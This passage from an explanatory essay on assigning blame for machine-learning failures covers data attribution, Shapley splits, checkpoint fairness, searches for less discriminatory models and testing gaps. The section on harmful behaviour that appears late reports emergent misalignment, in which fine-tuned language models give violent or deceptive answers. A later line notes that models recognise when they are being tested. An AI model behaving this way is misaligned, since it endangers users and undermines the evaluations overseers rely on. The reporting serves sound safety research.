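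TRAK, a well-known method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in only one document, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC fell less steeply, from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. An ordinary keyword search beat most of the specialised methods, though the distinctive names in the made-up facts gave it an advantage.

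Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the way the methods average the influence of all the words in a document. Only a handful of those words contain the evidence for a fact, and averaging them with the rest obscures it. The researchers therefore counted only the ten most influential words or word fragments in each document. They also changed the calculation so that words the model already predicts with confidence keep their influence. Together these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

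They then ran a more direct check on a different dataset, removing the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy on the facts in question fell by 8% with the original version of TRAK and by 40% with the improved calculation. For *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, researchers planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. When they removed the ten top-ranked examples for each falsehood and retrained the model, it repeated the falsehoods less often. So the better rankings do identify data that affects the model's answers. But the main comparison by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 hours of computing on high-end chips, for a fairly small model and its fine-tuning data alone. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using existing methods where the stakes are high, as in copyright disputes.

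Repetition in the training data also creates a problem that more accurate tracing would not solve. Suppose 50 web pages in a chatbot's training data make the same false claim about moles, and the chatbot repeats it to a patient. Deleting any one page would change almost nothing, so testing the pages one at a time would identify none of them as the cause. This resembles the employee's excuse that a colleague would have done the same thing, which Thompson rejected, and courts face a similar problem when they ask whether harm would have happened anyway. Deleting all 50 pages together would show their effect, but the investigator would have to decide which pages to group, and a different grouping can give a different answer.

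### Is bias a data problem?

In 2020, users of a program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces found that it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Some people blamed the training data, which did not represent White and non-White people equally. Others replied that no dataset will be perfectly balanced, and that a different learning objective would have given far better results.

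In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that choices about the model can amplify imbalances in the data. For instance, compressing a model to run on a phone may barely change its average accuracy but make it noticeably worse for groups that were rare in the training set. She also doubted that developers can always fix the data, because they often have no record of the characteristic they would need to balance. The invented company would have this problem if its images had no skin-tone labels.

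Hooker is right that the data is seldom the whole explanation. But the two sides in the Obama argument did not contradict each other, because it can be true both that better data would have prevented a failure and that a better algorithm would have. Blaming the data also does not excuse the developer, who chose it. The remaining question is how to divide responsibility between the choice of data and the choice of algorithm.

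Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, offered a formula for this. It builds on a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of people who work together. Data Shapley, an earlier method by Ghorbani and Zou, applies that rule to training examples. If v(S) is the performance of a model trained on a set S of examples, and there are n examples in all, then the value of example i is

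φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, note how much performance improves when i joins, and average this over all possible orders. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- An example that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Two examples with identical effects get the same.
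- The shares add up to the total performance.
- If two measures of performance are added together, so are the shares.

A dataset of 10,000 images has 2^10,000 subsets, which is too many to test, so researchers sample some of the orders in which examples can be added and stop early when further examples add little.

Data Shapley gives all the credit or blame to the data. Extended Shapley adds the learning algorithm as one more participant and compares it with a baseline algorithm. The algorithm's share is the average difference in performance between the two algorithms, over training sets of every size from empty to the full dataset.

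### Dividing 20 points between data and algorithm

The formula is easier to follow if the whole dataset counts as a single participant. Suppose the company in the invented case builds a second dataset with many more images of dark skin and picks a second algorithm that gives more weight to rare cases. It trains a model for each of the four combinations of dataset and algorithm, then tests the models on enough melanomas from dark-skinned patients to measure their catch rates reliably.

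| | Original algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70% | 76% |
| Better data | 82% | 90% |

The better data and the better algorithm together add 20 percentage points (90 − 70). The data's share is the average of what the better data adds with each algorithm. It adds 12 points with the original algorithm (82 − 70) and 14 with the better one (90 − 76), so its share is 13. The better algorithm adds 6 points with the original data and 8 with the better data, so its share is 7.

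The two changes would separately gain 12 and 6 points, or 18 in all. The other 2 points appear only when the company makes both changes, and the formula splits them equally. The equal split follows from the condition that participants with the same effect should get the same share. This condition is reasonable, but it is a choice that the measurements don't require.

Suppose a different alternative algorithm had been available, one that reaches 80% on the original data and still 90% on the better data. The better data then adds 12 points with the original algorithm but only 10 with the new one, so its share falls to 11 and the algorithm's share rises to 9. The shares change only because the investigator compares the original algorithm with a different one; the classifier the company sold and both datasets are the same.

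The investigator must therefore decide which alternative the company ought to have considered. It might be the method most competitors used at the time, or the best one in the research literature, even if it cost ten times as much to run. The investigator must also choose a dataset for comparison, and one that no company could have afforded would be an unfair standard. These are normative questions about what it was reasonable to expect, and they must be answered before the formula can produce any shares. Even then, a share of 13 points for "the data" does not mean that the data engineer is responsible for all 13, because the engineer may have worked within the product manager's image budget.

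An experiment by Yona and colleagues shows how much the comparison matters. They trained a program on 1,000 photographs to tell men from women. Only 21% of the photographs showed women, and 5% showed Black people. The program was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for White men than for Black women. Extended Shapley attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and only 0.8 to the data, which is surprising given how unbalanced the data were.

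Two comparisons explain this result. Yona and colleagues measured the algorithm against a perfectly even-handed baseline, and suggested using a program that always gives the same answer. That would not work for this task, because a program that always answered "man" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman. A program that guessed by coin toss would work. Such a baseline treats everyone alike because it learns nothing, so the comparison attributes almost any inequality to the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that a measure that also rewarded accuracy could shift some of the responsibility. The data's share reflects how the gap changed as they added more of the same 1,000 photographs. It does not measure what a balanced set of photographs would have achieved, which is what most people mean when they blame the data.

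The formula also averages over training sets of every size, including very small ones. When Yona and colleagues compared two methods for predicting ovarian cancer, the more complex one got a positive value because it had done better on smaller sets, even though it was less accurate on the full dataset (69.0% against 71.9%). That may interest a researcher, but a patient is affected only by the model trained on all the data. For a question about responsibility, a table of four combinations is probably more useful, because everyone can see what was compared.

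### Health costs as the wrong target

Sometimes a model fails because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. A well-known case is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

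The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its makers used cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A program that predicted costs correctly therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training new models on the same patients with different targets. When the models predicted the number of active chronic illnesses instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from about 14% to about 27%. This is also a counterfactual test, but it varies a decision, the choice of target, rather than the patients.

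Data attribution would probably have missed the fault. The cost records were accurate, so no particular record was to blame, and deleting some of them would have left a model that still predicted costs. One could call this a data problem, because the records measured spending rather than need, or a model design problem. Naming the decision to use cost as the target is more useful, because one can then ask who made it and whether they should have known better.

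### Tracing a failure to a stage

An investigator may suspect a whole stage of training and not a particular set of examples. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S as

τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

Here x is a test case, such as one patient's photograph, and γ measures how well the model does on it. θ_K stands for the finished model's weights after K training steps, and θ_K(0_S) for the weights it would have had if the developers had skipped stage S but carried out the others. A positive τ means the stage helped.

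Suppose the invented company had bought a general image model, trained it on the 10,000 skin images, and then refined it on pictures from a new type of camera. The finished classifier catches 70% of melanomas on dark skin. If it would have caught 78% without the camera stage, then τ for that stage is 70 − 78 = −8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues estimate τ without retraining, in four steps:

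1. During training, the developer saves a record of how each step changed the weights.
2. For each step in the stage, the estimator calculates how the later steps would have enlarged or shrunk that change by the end of training.
3. It multiplies the resulting difference in the final weights by how sensitive the model's performance is to each weight.
4. It adds up the results for all the steps in the stage.

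Only the third step involves the test case, so an investigator can reuse most of the work for every new patient. The second step is the weak point because it assumes that small differences stay small. Over a long training run, they can grow until the estimate is worthless. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps left when the stage begins. Late stages should therefore generally be easier to judge than early ones.

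In a simple demonstration, they trained a network on handwritten digits without any 4s, except for a single 4 inserted at step 30. The estimator correctly identified that step as the one that most helped the network recognise 4s. It also found that the step slightly hurt recognition of 9s, which look similar. For harder tests, they trained models in three stages and compared the estimates with the results of actually skipping a stage and retraining. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

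| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs of celebrities | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments online | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts on chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The X-ray test comes closest to the skin-cancer example because each stage used images from a different country (the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam). The hair-colour results fit the expectation that late stages are easier, but the X-ray results do not, since the last stage had the lowest correlation.

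The estimates can also guide repairs. In the celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so a model may learn to detect women instead of blond hair. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and found the two that taught the model the most about gender. When they retrained without those two stages, the model relied less on gender.

Keeping the necessary records made training the image models take three to six times as long, but fine-tuning small language models took only 10 to 20 per cent longer. It is not yet known whether the method can work for the largest models. The method was also worse at locating deliberately corrupted images when they were spread evenly through the training than when they were concentrated in a few batches. This is a drawback for ordinary investigations too, because developers normally shuffle their data, which would scatter one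 clinic's wrong labels in the same way.

Even an exact value of τ can be misleading, because it measures the effect of carrying out a stage rather than skipping it. A chatbot could hardly form a sentence without its long first stage of training, so that stage will look helpful on most tests even if carelessly chosen data taught the model something harmful. It is usually more useful to ask whether the developers should have carried out the stage differently. Stages also interact. If two of them taught the classifier the same bad shortcut, skipping either one would leave the shortcut in place, and both could have a τ close to zero.

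Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence that an individual was at fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data, labelling and equipment. In the invented case, the engineer who ran the camera stage may have had no say in which hospitals supplied the pictures. The company could use the score of minus 8 to decide where to start asking questions.

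### Who can run these tests?

Nearly all of these methods require things that only the developer has. Retraining requires the original data and code. Influence methods need the model's weights as well as the data, and the most accurate of them have to reproduce the training run exactly. Stage attribution needs a record of the run, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that one might reconstruct it roughly from saved checkpoints. A patient's lawyer normally has none of this, nor does an app developer who rents the classifier from another company.

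Outsiders can test how a system behaves, and with good enough records they can sometimes trace a failure to its source. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias because they had unusual access to the program's scores for real patients and to those patients' health records and costs. Inspecting the training data is a poor substitute for testing the model, since data that passes inspection can still cause harm.

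If only the developer can run the tests, it can choose which results to publish. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk, and the invented company would have an obvious motive to publish a calculation that attributed most of the 20 points to an outside supplier's data. A regulator or court could ask the company to repeat the calculation with a different reference algorithm, but the company could do so only if it had kept the data, code and settings it used.

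## When is it a fault to stop training or searching?

The company in the invented case could always have trained its classifier for another day, or trained a second one and compared the two. Every developer has to stop somewhere, and a critic can nearly always point to a further attempt that might have gone better. Choi calls the search for a satisfactory model tedious and unpredictable, so the existence of a better model does not prove that anyone was careless. Fault depends more on what the developer knew when it stopped and what it could have found out with reasonable effort.

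### Validation loss and budgets

Engineers usually decide when to end training by watching the validation loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the validation set. In a common form of early stopping, they measure it after every epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. If the loss has not improved for some number of epochs, say five, they stop and go back to the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Someone has to choose that number. Often the budget runs out first, and the team keeps the last checkpoint.

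A model's loss can rise even as it gets more answers right, because loss also depends on the model's confidence and a few very confident mistakes can push it up. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 training runs in which language models learned mostly mathematics from small datasets. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. But the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was, on average, 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. Choosing the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers worked better, though Chang and colleagues could not show that it beat keeping the last checkpoint.

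An engineer who keeps the last checkpoint has done nothing obviously wrong in terms of average accuracy. The choice is harder to defend if another checkpoint has the same average accuracy but makes errors on different people.

### Checkpoints that fail different people

In the invented case, a team that judged checkpoints by the total number of melanomas caught would have rejected the checkpoint that caught 28 of the 30 melanomas on dark skin, because it caught one fewer overall.

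Real models vary in this way too. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to predict from US census data whether people had high incomes. Overall performance had settled by epoch 100, but the difference in error rates between men and women kept changing over the next 200 epochs, often sharply from one epoch to the next. High-earning women, the smallest group in the data, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change at least once.

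The order of the training examples explained most of this. When Ganesh and colleagues gave 50 runs different starting weights but shuffled the data identically, the gap between men and women rose and fell almost in step across runs (an average correlation of 0.94). With the same starting weights and different shuffles, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent examples had the strongest effect. One extra epoch with the examples in a chosen order could narrow the gap about as well as standard methods for reducing bias, or widen it, with little change in overall performance. How well a model serves small groups when training ends is therefore partly a matter of chance, and a dishonest developer could manipulate it.

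Checking for this takes little computation. The gaps at different epochs of a single run had nearly the same spread as the gaps across 200 separate runs, so a developer can learn a lot from checkpoints it has already saved. A developer that has these checkpoints and knows which group each test case belongs to has little excuse for comparing only the averages.

Skin images show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in some random starting weights. Their accuracy varied more on particular skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for type II, a fair skin type on a six-point scale (p = 0.29), but less easily for the darker type IV (p = 0.03). Since they tested four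 types, one result of 0.03 is only suggestive. Type V, darker still, had only 109 images, too few for a reliable answer.

They found much clearer differences among 50 general image classifiers that also differed only in their random seed. These models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. A developer who picks one of these models by its test score alone leaves its behaviour elsewhere to chance.

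Thirty melanomas would also be too few for the invented company to choose a checkpoint by. If it had 60 checkpoints that each truly caught 70% of melanomas on dark skin, and their errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one caught 26 or more of the 30 by luck. Real checkpoints from the same run make many of the same errors, so luck would matter less, but the company would still need more test images before it could trust the version that caught 28. How much testing a developer should do is a separate question from when to stop training, but a developer who tests too little cannot make a sensible stopping decision.

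### Harmful behaviour that appears late

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, can do damage that does not show up in the validation loss. In 2025 researchers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave violent or deceptive answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on computer code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment.

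In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked when misalignment appears during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code and, for comparison, on secure code, then had each model complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. In the completion from the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large Chinese model, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the flawed-code version's completion the speaker fetched a gun.

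Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. In these seven cases, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of its task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than the secure version. In five of the seven cases, the developer could have stopped training before any measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. An engineer who watched only the coding task would probably have continued, since the model was still improving at it.

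Early stopping did not help when the harmful lesson was part of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, at about 39% progress on average, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The fault there would lie in the choice of data. The early checkpoints may also have been less safe than they appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly worse than the secure version, which does not rule out a small effect. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of one model, Qwen3-235B, did about as badly as the fully trained one.

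Other safeguards can also fail if training goes on too long. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that identifies the internal features responsible for misalignment and discourages training from strengthening them. The method reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning.

It would be unreasonable to blame a small company in 2024 for missing an effect that nobody had described. By late 2026 a developer who fine-tunes a large model has been warned, and testing a few checkpoints for behaviour outside the task takes little effort. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out that customers who fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service cannot do this, because they do not get access to the intermediate checkpoints. With GPT-4o, the two researchers could only make each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept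 97.7% of the task performance. A provider that withholds the checkpoints should bear some of the responsibility for what its customers could not see.

### A duty to search for a fairer model

Besides choosing among the checkpoints it already has, a developer can train more models. Researchers call it model multiplicity when many models are about equally accurate but differ in other ways, such as which people they make wrong predictions about. This has practical importance under American discrimination law.

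Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company can be liable for a policy that disadvantages a protected group even if it never meant to discriminate. The person suing has to show that the policy has this effect, and the company then has to show that the policy serves a real business need. The company can still lose if there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another policy that would have served the need as well with less disparity. Lenders' scoring models and employers' hiring models both count as policies under this doctrine.

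In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that, because of model multiplicity, a fairer and equally accurate model almost always exists. They conclude that companies should have a duty to search for one, and propose two ways to impose it. A company defending its model in court would have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model. Regulations would also require companies to search while building a model, whether or not anyone sues. The first proposal would help people who sue, since a rejected loan applicant can hardly train alternative models without the lender's data.

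Sceptics doubt that searching for less discriminatory models reduces disparities much, and worry that the search has no clear stopping point. One financial-services blog complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Federal guidance did little to resolve these concerns. In 2020 the housing department, HUD, said that a company need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out.

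Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) concede part of this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They argue that no purely quantitative definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work and that the law must ask what is reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider them weak. The reasonableness standard seems a fair answer to the complaint, since courts often require reasonable efforts without saying in advance how much effort is enough. Still, a company would understandably want to know this before it spends the money.

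### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination, and that the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact provisions in December. In January 2026 HUD proposed withdrawing its rule as well. However, disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act does not depend on that rule, because courts have recognised it in earlier cases, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes.

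The rules changed most in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had recently been urging lenders to search for fairer models. In April 2026 it published a rule, in force since July 21, that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulation had included it since 1977. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that trained one model and stopped would rarely leave such evidence.

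The rule may be overturned. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against it, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. This is a serious objection to any search for fairer models, because a lender that picks a model for its effect on racial groups is taking race into account, even if the model itself does not use race.

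The Fair Housing Act and some state laws therefore still give a national mortgage lender reason to search, though federal agencies are unlikely to force it to.

### When is another model worth $2,000?

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide when a search has gone on long enough. They measure disparity as the difference between two groups' selection rates, such as the shares of applicants who get a loan, but the method works for any measure that runs from 0 to 1. The invented company could use the difference between its catch rates on light and dark skin. The method has four steps:

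1. The company fixes its training procedure and the minimum accuracy it needs. It also sets c, the cost of training one more model, and b, the value of reducing the disparity by one unit.
2. It trains a model with fresh random choices, discards it if it is not accurate enough, and measures the disparity on data held back from training.
3. It keeps the model with the lowest measured disparity so far.
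4. It stops after τ models, once b·E[U_τ − U_(τ+1)] ≤ c.

U_τ is the true disparity of the best model after τ attempts, U_(τ+1) is the same figure after one more attempt, and E means expected value. The company stops when the expected improvement from one more model is worth no more than that model costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one more model costs $2,000 and that each percentage-point reduction in disparity is worth $10,000. The company should stop when the expected gain is below 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 points. If the next model has a 10% chance of being better, and better models reduce the disparity by 3 points on average, the expected gain is 0.3 points, worth $3,000, so the company should continue. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected gain is worth only $1,500 and the company should stop.

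The company does not know these chances, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on them. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next model beats the best of t models is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit holds for every t at once, so the company can check after each model and stop whenever it likes. The disparity cannot fall below zero, so the improvement cannot exceed the current disparity. Multiplying the two limits gives the most the company could expect to gain. The table assumes that the best model so far has a disparity of 10 points.

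| Models trained | Limit on the chance of a better one | Limit on the expected gain | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 4.39 points | $43,900 |
| 60 | 11.3% | 1.13 points | $11,300 |
| 200 | 4.1% | 0.41 points | $4,100 |
| 452 | 2.0% | 0.20 points | $2,000 |

The company would need 452 models, at a cost of $904,000, to prove that it could stop. By its own figures, removing the disparity entirely would be worth only $100,000, so the proof isn't worth buying. The limit is conservative because it covers the possibility that any better model would have no disparity at all. If the company could justify assuming that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the limit would halve and 205 models would be enough. Without that assumption, 70 models would be enough if the best disparity so far were 2 points instead of 10.

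The method makes more sense when models are cheap to train. Hays and colleagues tested it on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three standard kinds of model, all much simpler than large neural networks. They trained about four million models for roughly $0.00004 each. The disparity often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five, which supports the claim that fairer models of similar accuracy exist. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a point on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The algorithm has no access to the true gains, so it typically trained tens of models too many, and even more on the mortgage data.

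These results show that the search need not be endless, at least for small models. They may not apply to banks, which have far more data. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to differ less from one another, so retraining would bring smaller gains.

Even a valid certificate covers only the training procedure that the company fixed at the start. If the invented company trained 452 classifiers on the same 10,000 images, it would learn almost nothing about what more images of dark skin would have done. The certificate also wouldn't show whether the labels were wrong. The model with the lowest measured disparity probably scored better on its test partly by chance, and the proof assumes that this effect does not shrink as the search goes on. A low disparity also does not always benefit patients, since a classifier can reach it by missing more melanomas on light skin. The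 minimum accuracy limits this but does not rule it out.

The most contestable figure is b, because the company chooses it and patients bear the consequences. A company that valued a one-point fall at $1,000 could stop as soon as the expected gain was below 2 points. Hays and colleagues suggest that an outsider could work backwards from the decision to stop. If the company refused to spend $2,000 for an expected gain of half a point, it valued a full point at less than $4,000. A regulator or court could ask whether that was a defensible price for missing one more melanoma in every hundred on dark skin. Negligence law sometimes similarly weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk.

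### Training cutoffs

A developer also has to stop collecting data at some point, so every model has a cutoff. The cutoff is not a fault in itself. Harm comes when people rely on the model for information missing from its training data.

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot with a stated cutoff of January 2026, and the recommended dose of a drug changed in mid-2025. A pharmacist who knows the cutoff may reasonably assume that the chatbot's answer reflects the change. But *Dated Data* found that a stated cutoff can be wrong for a particular source, and the chatbot may have learned from many pages with the old dose and only a few with the new one. The stated cutoff could then do more harm than no date, because it encourages the pharmacist not to check.

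The developer could have discovered this by asking the model about changes with known dates in the subjects for which it sells the chatbot. *LLMLagBench* estimated a cutoff that DeepSeek had not published, so a developer with full access to its own data can hardly claim the task was too difficult. The hospital also bears some responsibility, because it chose to use the chatbot for questions whose answers change and could have connected it to a current drug database.

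Retraining an outdated model on newer data brings back the earlier problem. The new model will have seen its examples in a different order, and Ganesh and colleagues found that this alone can change how well a model works for a small group. A company that updates its classifier and checks only average performance could replace the old model with one that misses more melanomas on dark skin.

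## When is a gap in testing the developer's fault?

Suppose the invented company didn't work out before release that its classifier caught only 21 of the 30 melanomas on dark skin. The company could reply that it tested the classifier on 1,000 melanomas and that no developer can test everything. Both points are true, so a gap in testing is not a fault in itself. It becomes one if the developer could have foreseen that the system might fail on the untested cases, and could have tested them at a reasonable cost given the possible harm.

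### Five kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a group or a use that the developers left out of testing. They might test a skin-cancer classifier on no images of dark skin, or test it alone when doctors will be working with it. A test without doctors will not show whether they skip biopsies because the classifier labels a mole harmless. Developers can usually foresee gaps like these, because they know who their customers are and can compare those customers' patients with the test set.

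Sometimes developers test a group but report only an average. This is the hardest gap to excuse, since they already have the results and only need to break them down by group.

Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. If both come from the same clinics and cameras, a high score is weak evidence that the model will work well at a hospital with different cameras.

Developers are much harder to blame for failing to measure behaviour that nobody had thought of, such as the violent answers some language models gave after fine-tuning on flawed code. But sometimes a tester raises a concern and managers release the system anyway. They can't claim they had no warning, so the dispute is about whether they had a good reason to release it.

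Several of these gaps are normal in published research. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision, of which 195 evaluated a model. Of these, 175 used test data with the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind. Only 26 gave error bars or another measure of uncertainty. Few papers broke results down by group, and none analysed fairness.

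Hutchinson and colleagues explain this by what researchers want to know, which is usually whether one learning algorithm is better than another. A hospital wants to know what will happen to its patients. Anyone who treats a model's accuracy as the answer to the hospital's question makes six assumptions:

- Only the consequences of using the model matter, and not, for example, whether people consented to the use of their photographs.
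- One can judge the model's answers apart from the people and systems around it.
- Once the model has answered, the input no longer matters, so there is no need to check which patients got the wrong answers.
- A number can express the benefit or harm to each person, and it makes sense to average these numbers.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the cases that will arise in use.

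The assumption that all errors are equally bad is clearly false in medicine, where a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If a test set held 1,000 melanomas and 9,000 harmless moles, a program that called all of them harmless would be 90% accurate but miss every melanoma.

Research papers are weak evidence of how companies test their products, but developers' tools have some of the same shortcomings. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) studied the software that developers use to run tests, drawing on 16,560 problem reports, and found gaps in the adoption of uncertainty estimates and of alerts for when a new version does worse than the old one.

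### What 30 melanomas can show

The invented classifier's average of 94% hides a gap between 94.7% on lighter skin and 70% on dark skin. Dark skin accounts for only 3% of the test, so even if the classifier had missed all 30 dark-skin cases, it would still have scored 91.9%.

The company might object that 30 cases are too few to prove anything. One can check this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. A standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

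[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.70 and n = 30, this gives 0.677 ± 0.156, or about 52% to 83%. For the 970 other melanomas, the interval runs from about 93% to 96%.

The company therefore cannot say whether the classifier catches half or four-fifths of the melanomas on dark skin, but it can say that the classifier does worse on them. If the true detection rate were 94.7% for everyone, a result as bad as 21 out of 30 would occur only about once in 60,000 tests. The company should collect more cases because the sample is small, but the small sample does not excuse releasing the classifier without a warning.

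The company would need roughly 320 melanomas from dark-skinned patients to narrow the interval to about five points either way. If it kept collecting at random and 3% of its cases came from such patients, it would have to gather over 10,000 melanomas. Approaching hospitals that treat many dark-skinned patients would take much less work. Finding the problem in the first place would have taken even less. If the photographs had no skin-tone labels, a dermatologist could have labeled all 1,000 melanomas in about 17 hours, at one minute each.

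When developers break results down by group, some groups will look bad by chance. If a company checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It helps to decide beforehand which groups matter and what performance to expect for each. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about robustness, which is whether a model behaves as expected in unusual conditions. To test for it, developers have to define their expectations rigorously, and others can then hold them to those expectations.

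### The rule of three

A developer may also run many tests and see no failures. Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 independent medical questions without giving dangerous advice. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

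A rate just under 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a popular product. If people asked the chatbot a million medical questions a day, it could give dangerous advice almost 1,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests with no dangerous advice. The questions must also be independent and typical of what users ask. If the 3,000 questions were 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, the result would be much weaker evidence.

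By the same rule, even if the invented classifier had caught all 30 melanomas on dark skin, the company could only have concluded that it misses fewer than about 10% of such melanomas. It missed 5.3% of the other melanomas, so no result on 30 cases could have shown that it worked equally well for both groups. The company could have known this before it ran the test.

Recent language models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

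### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The usual benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The table gives the error rates they found in spring 2017.

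| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

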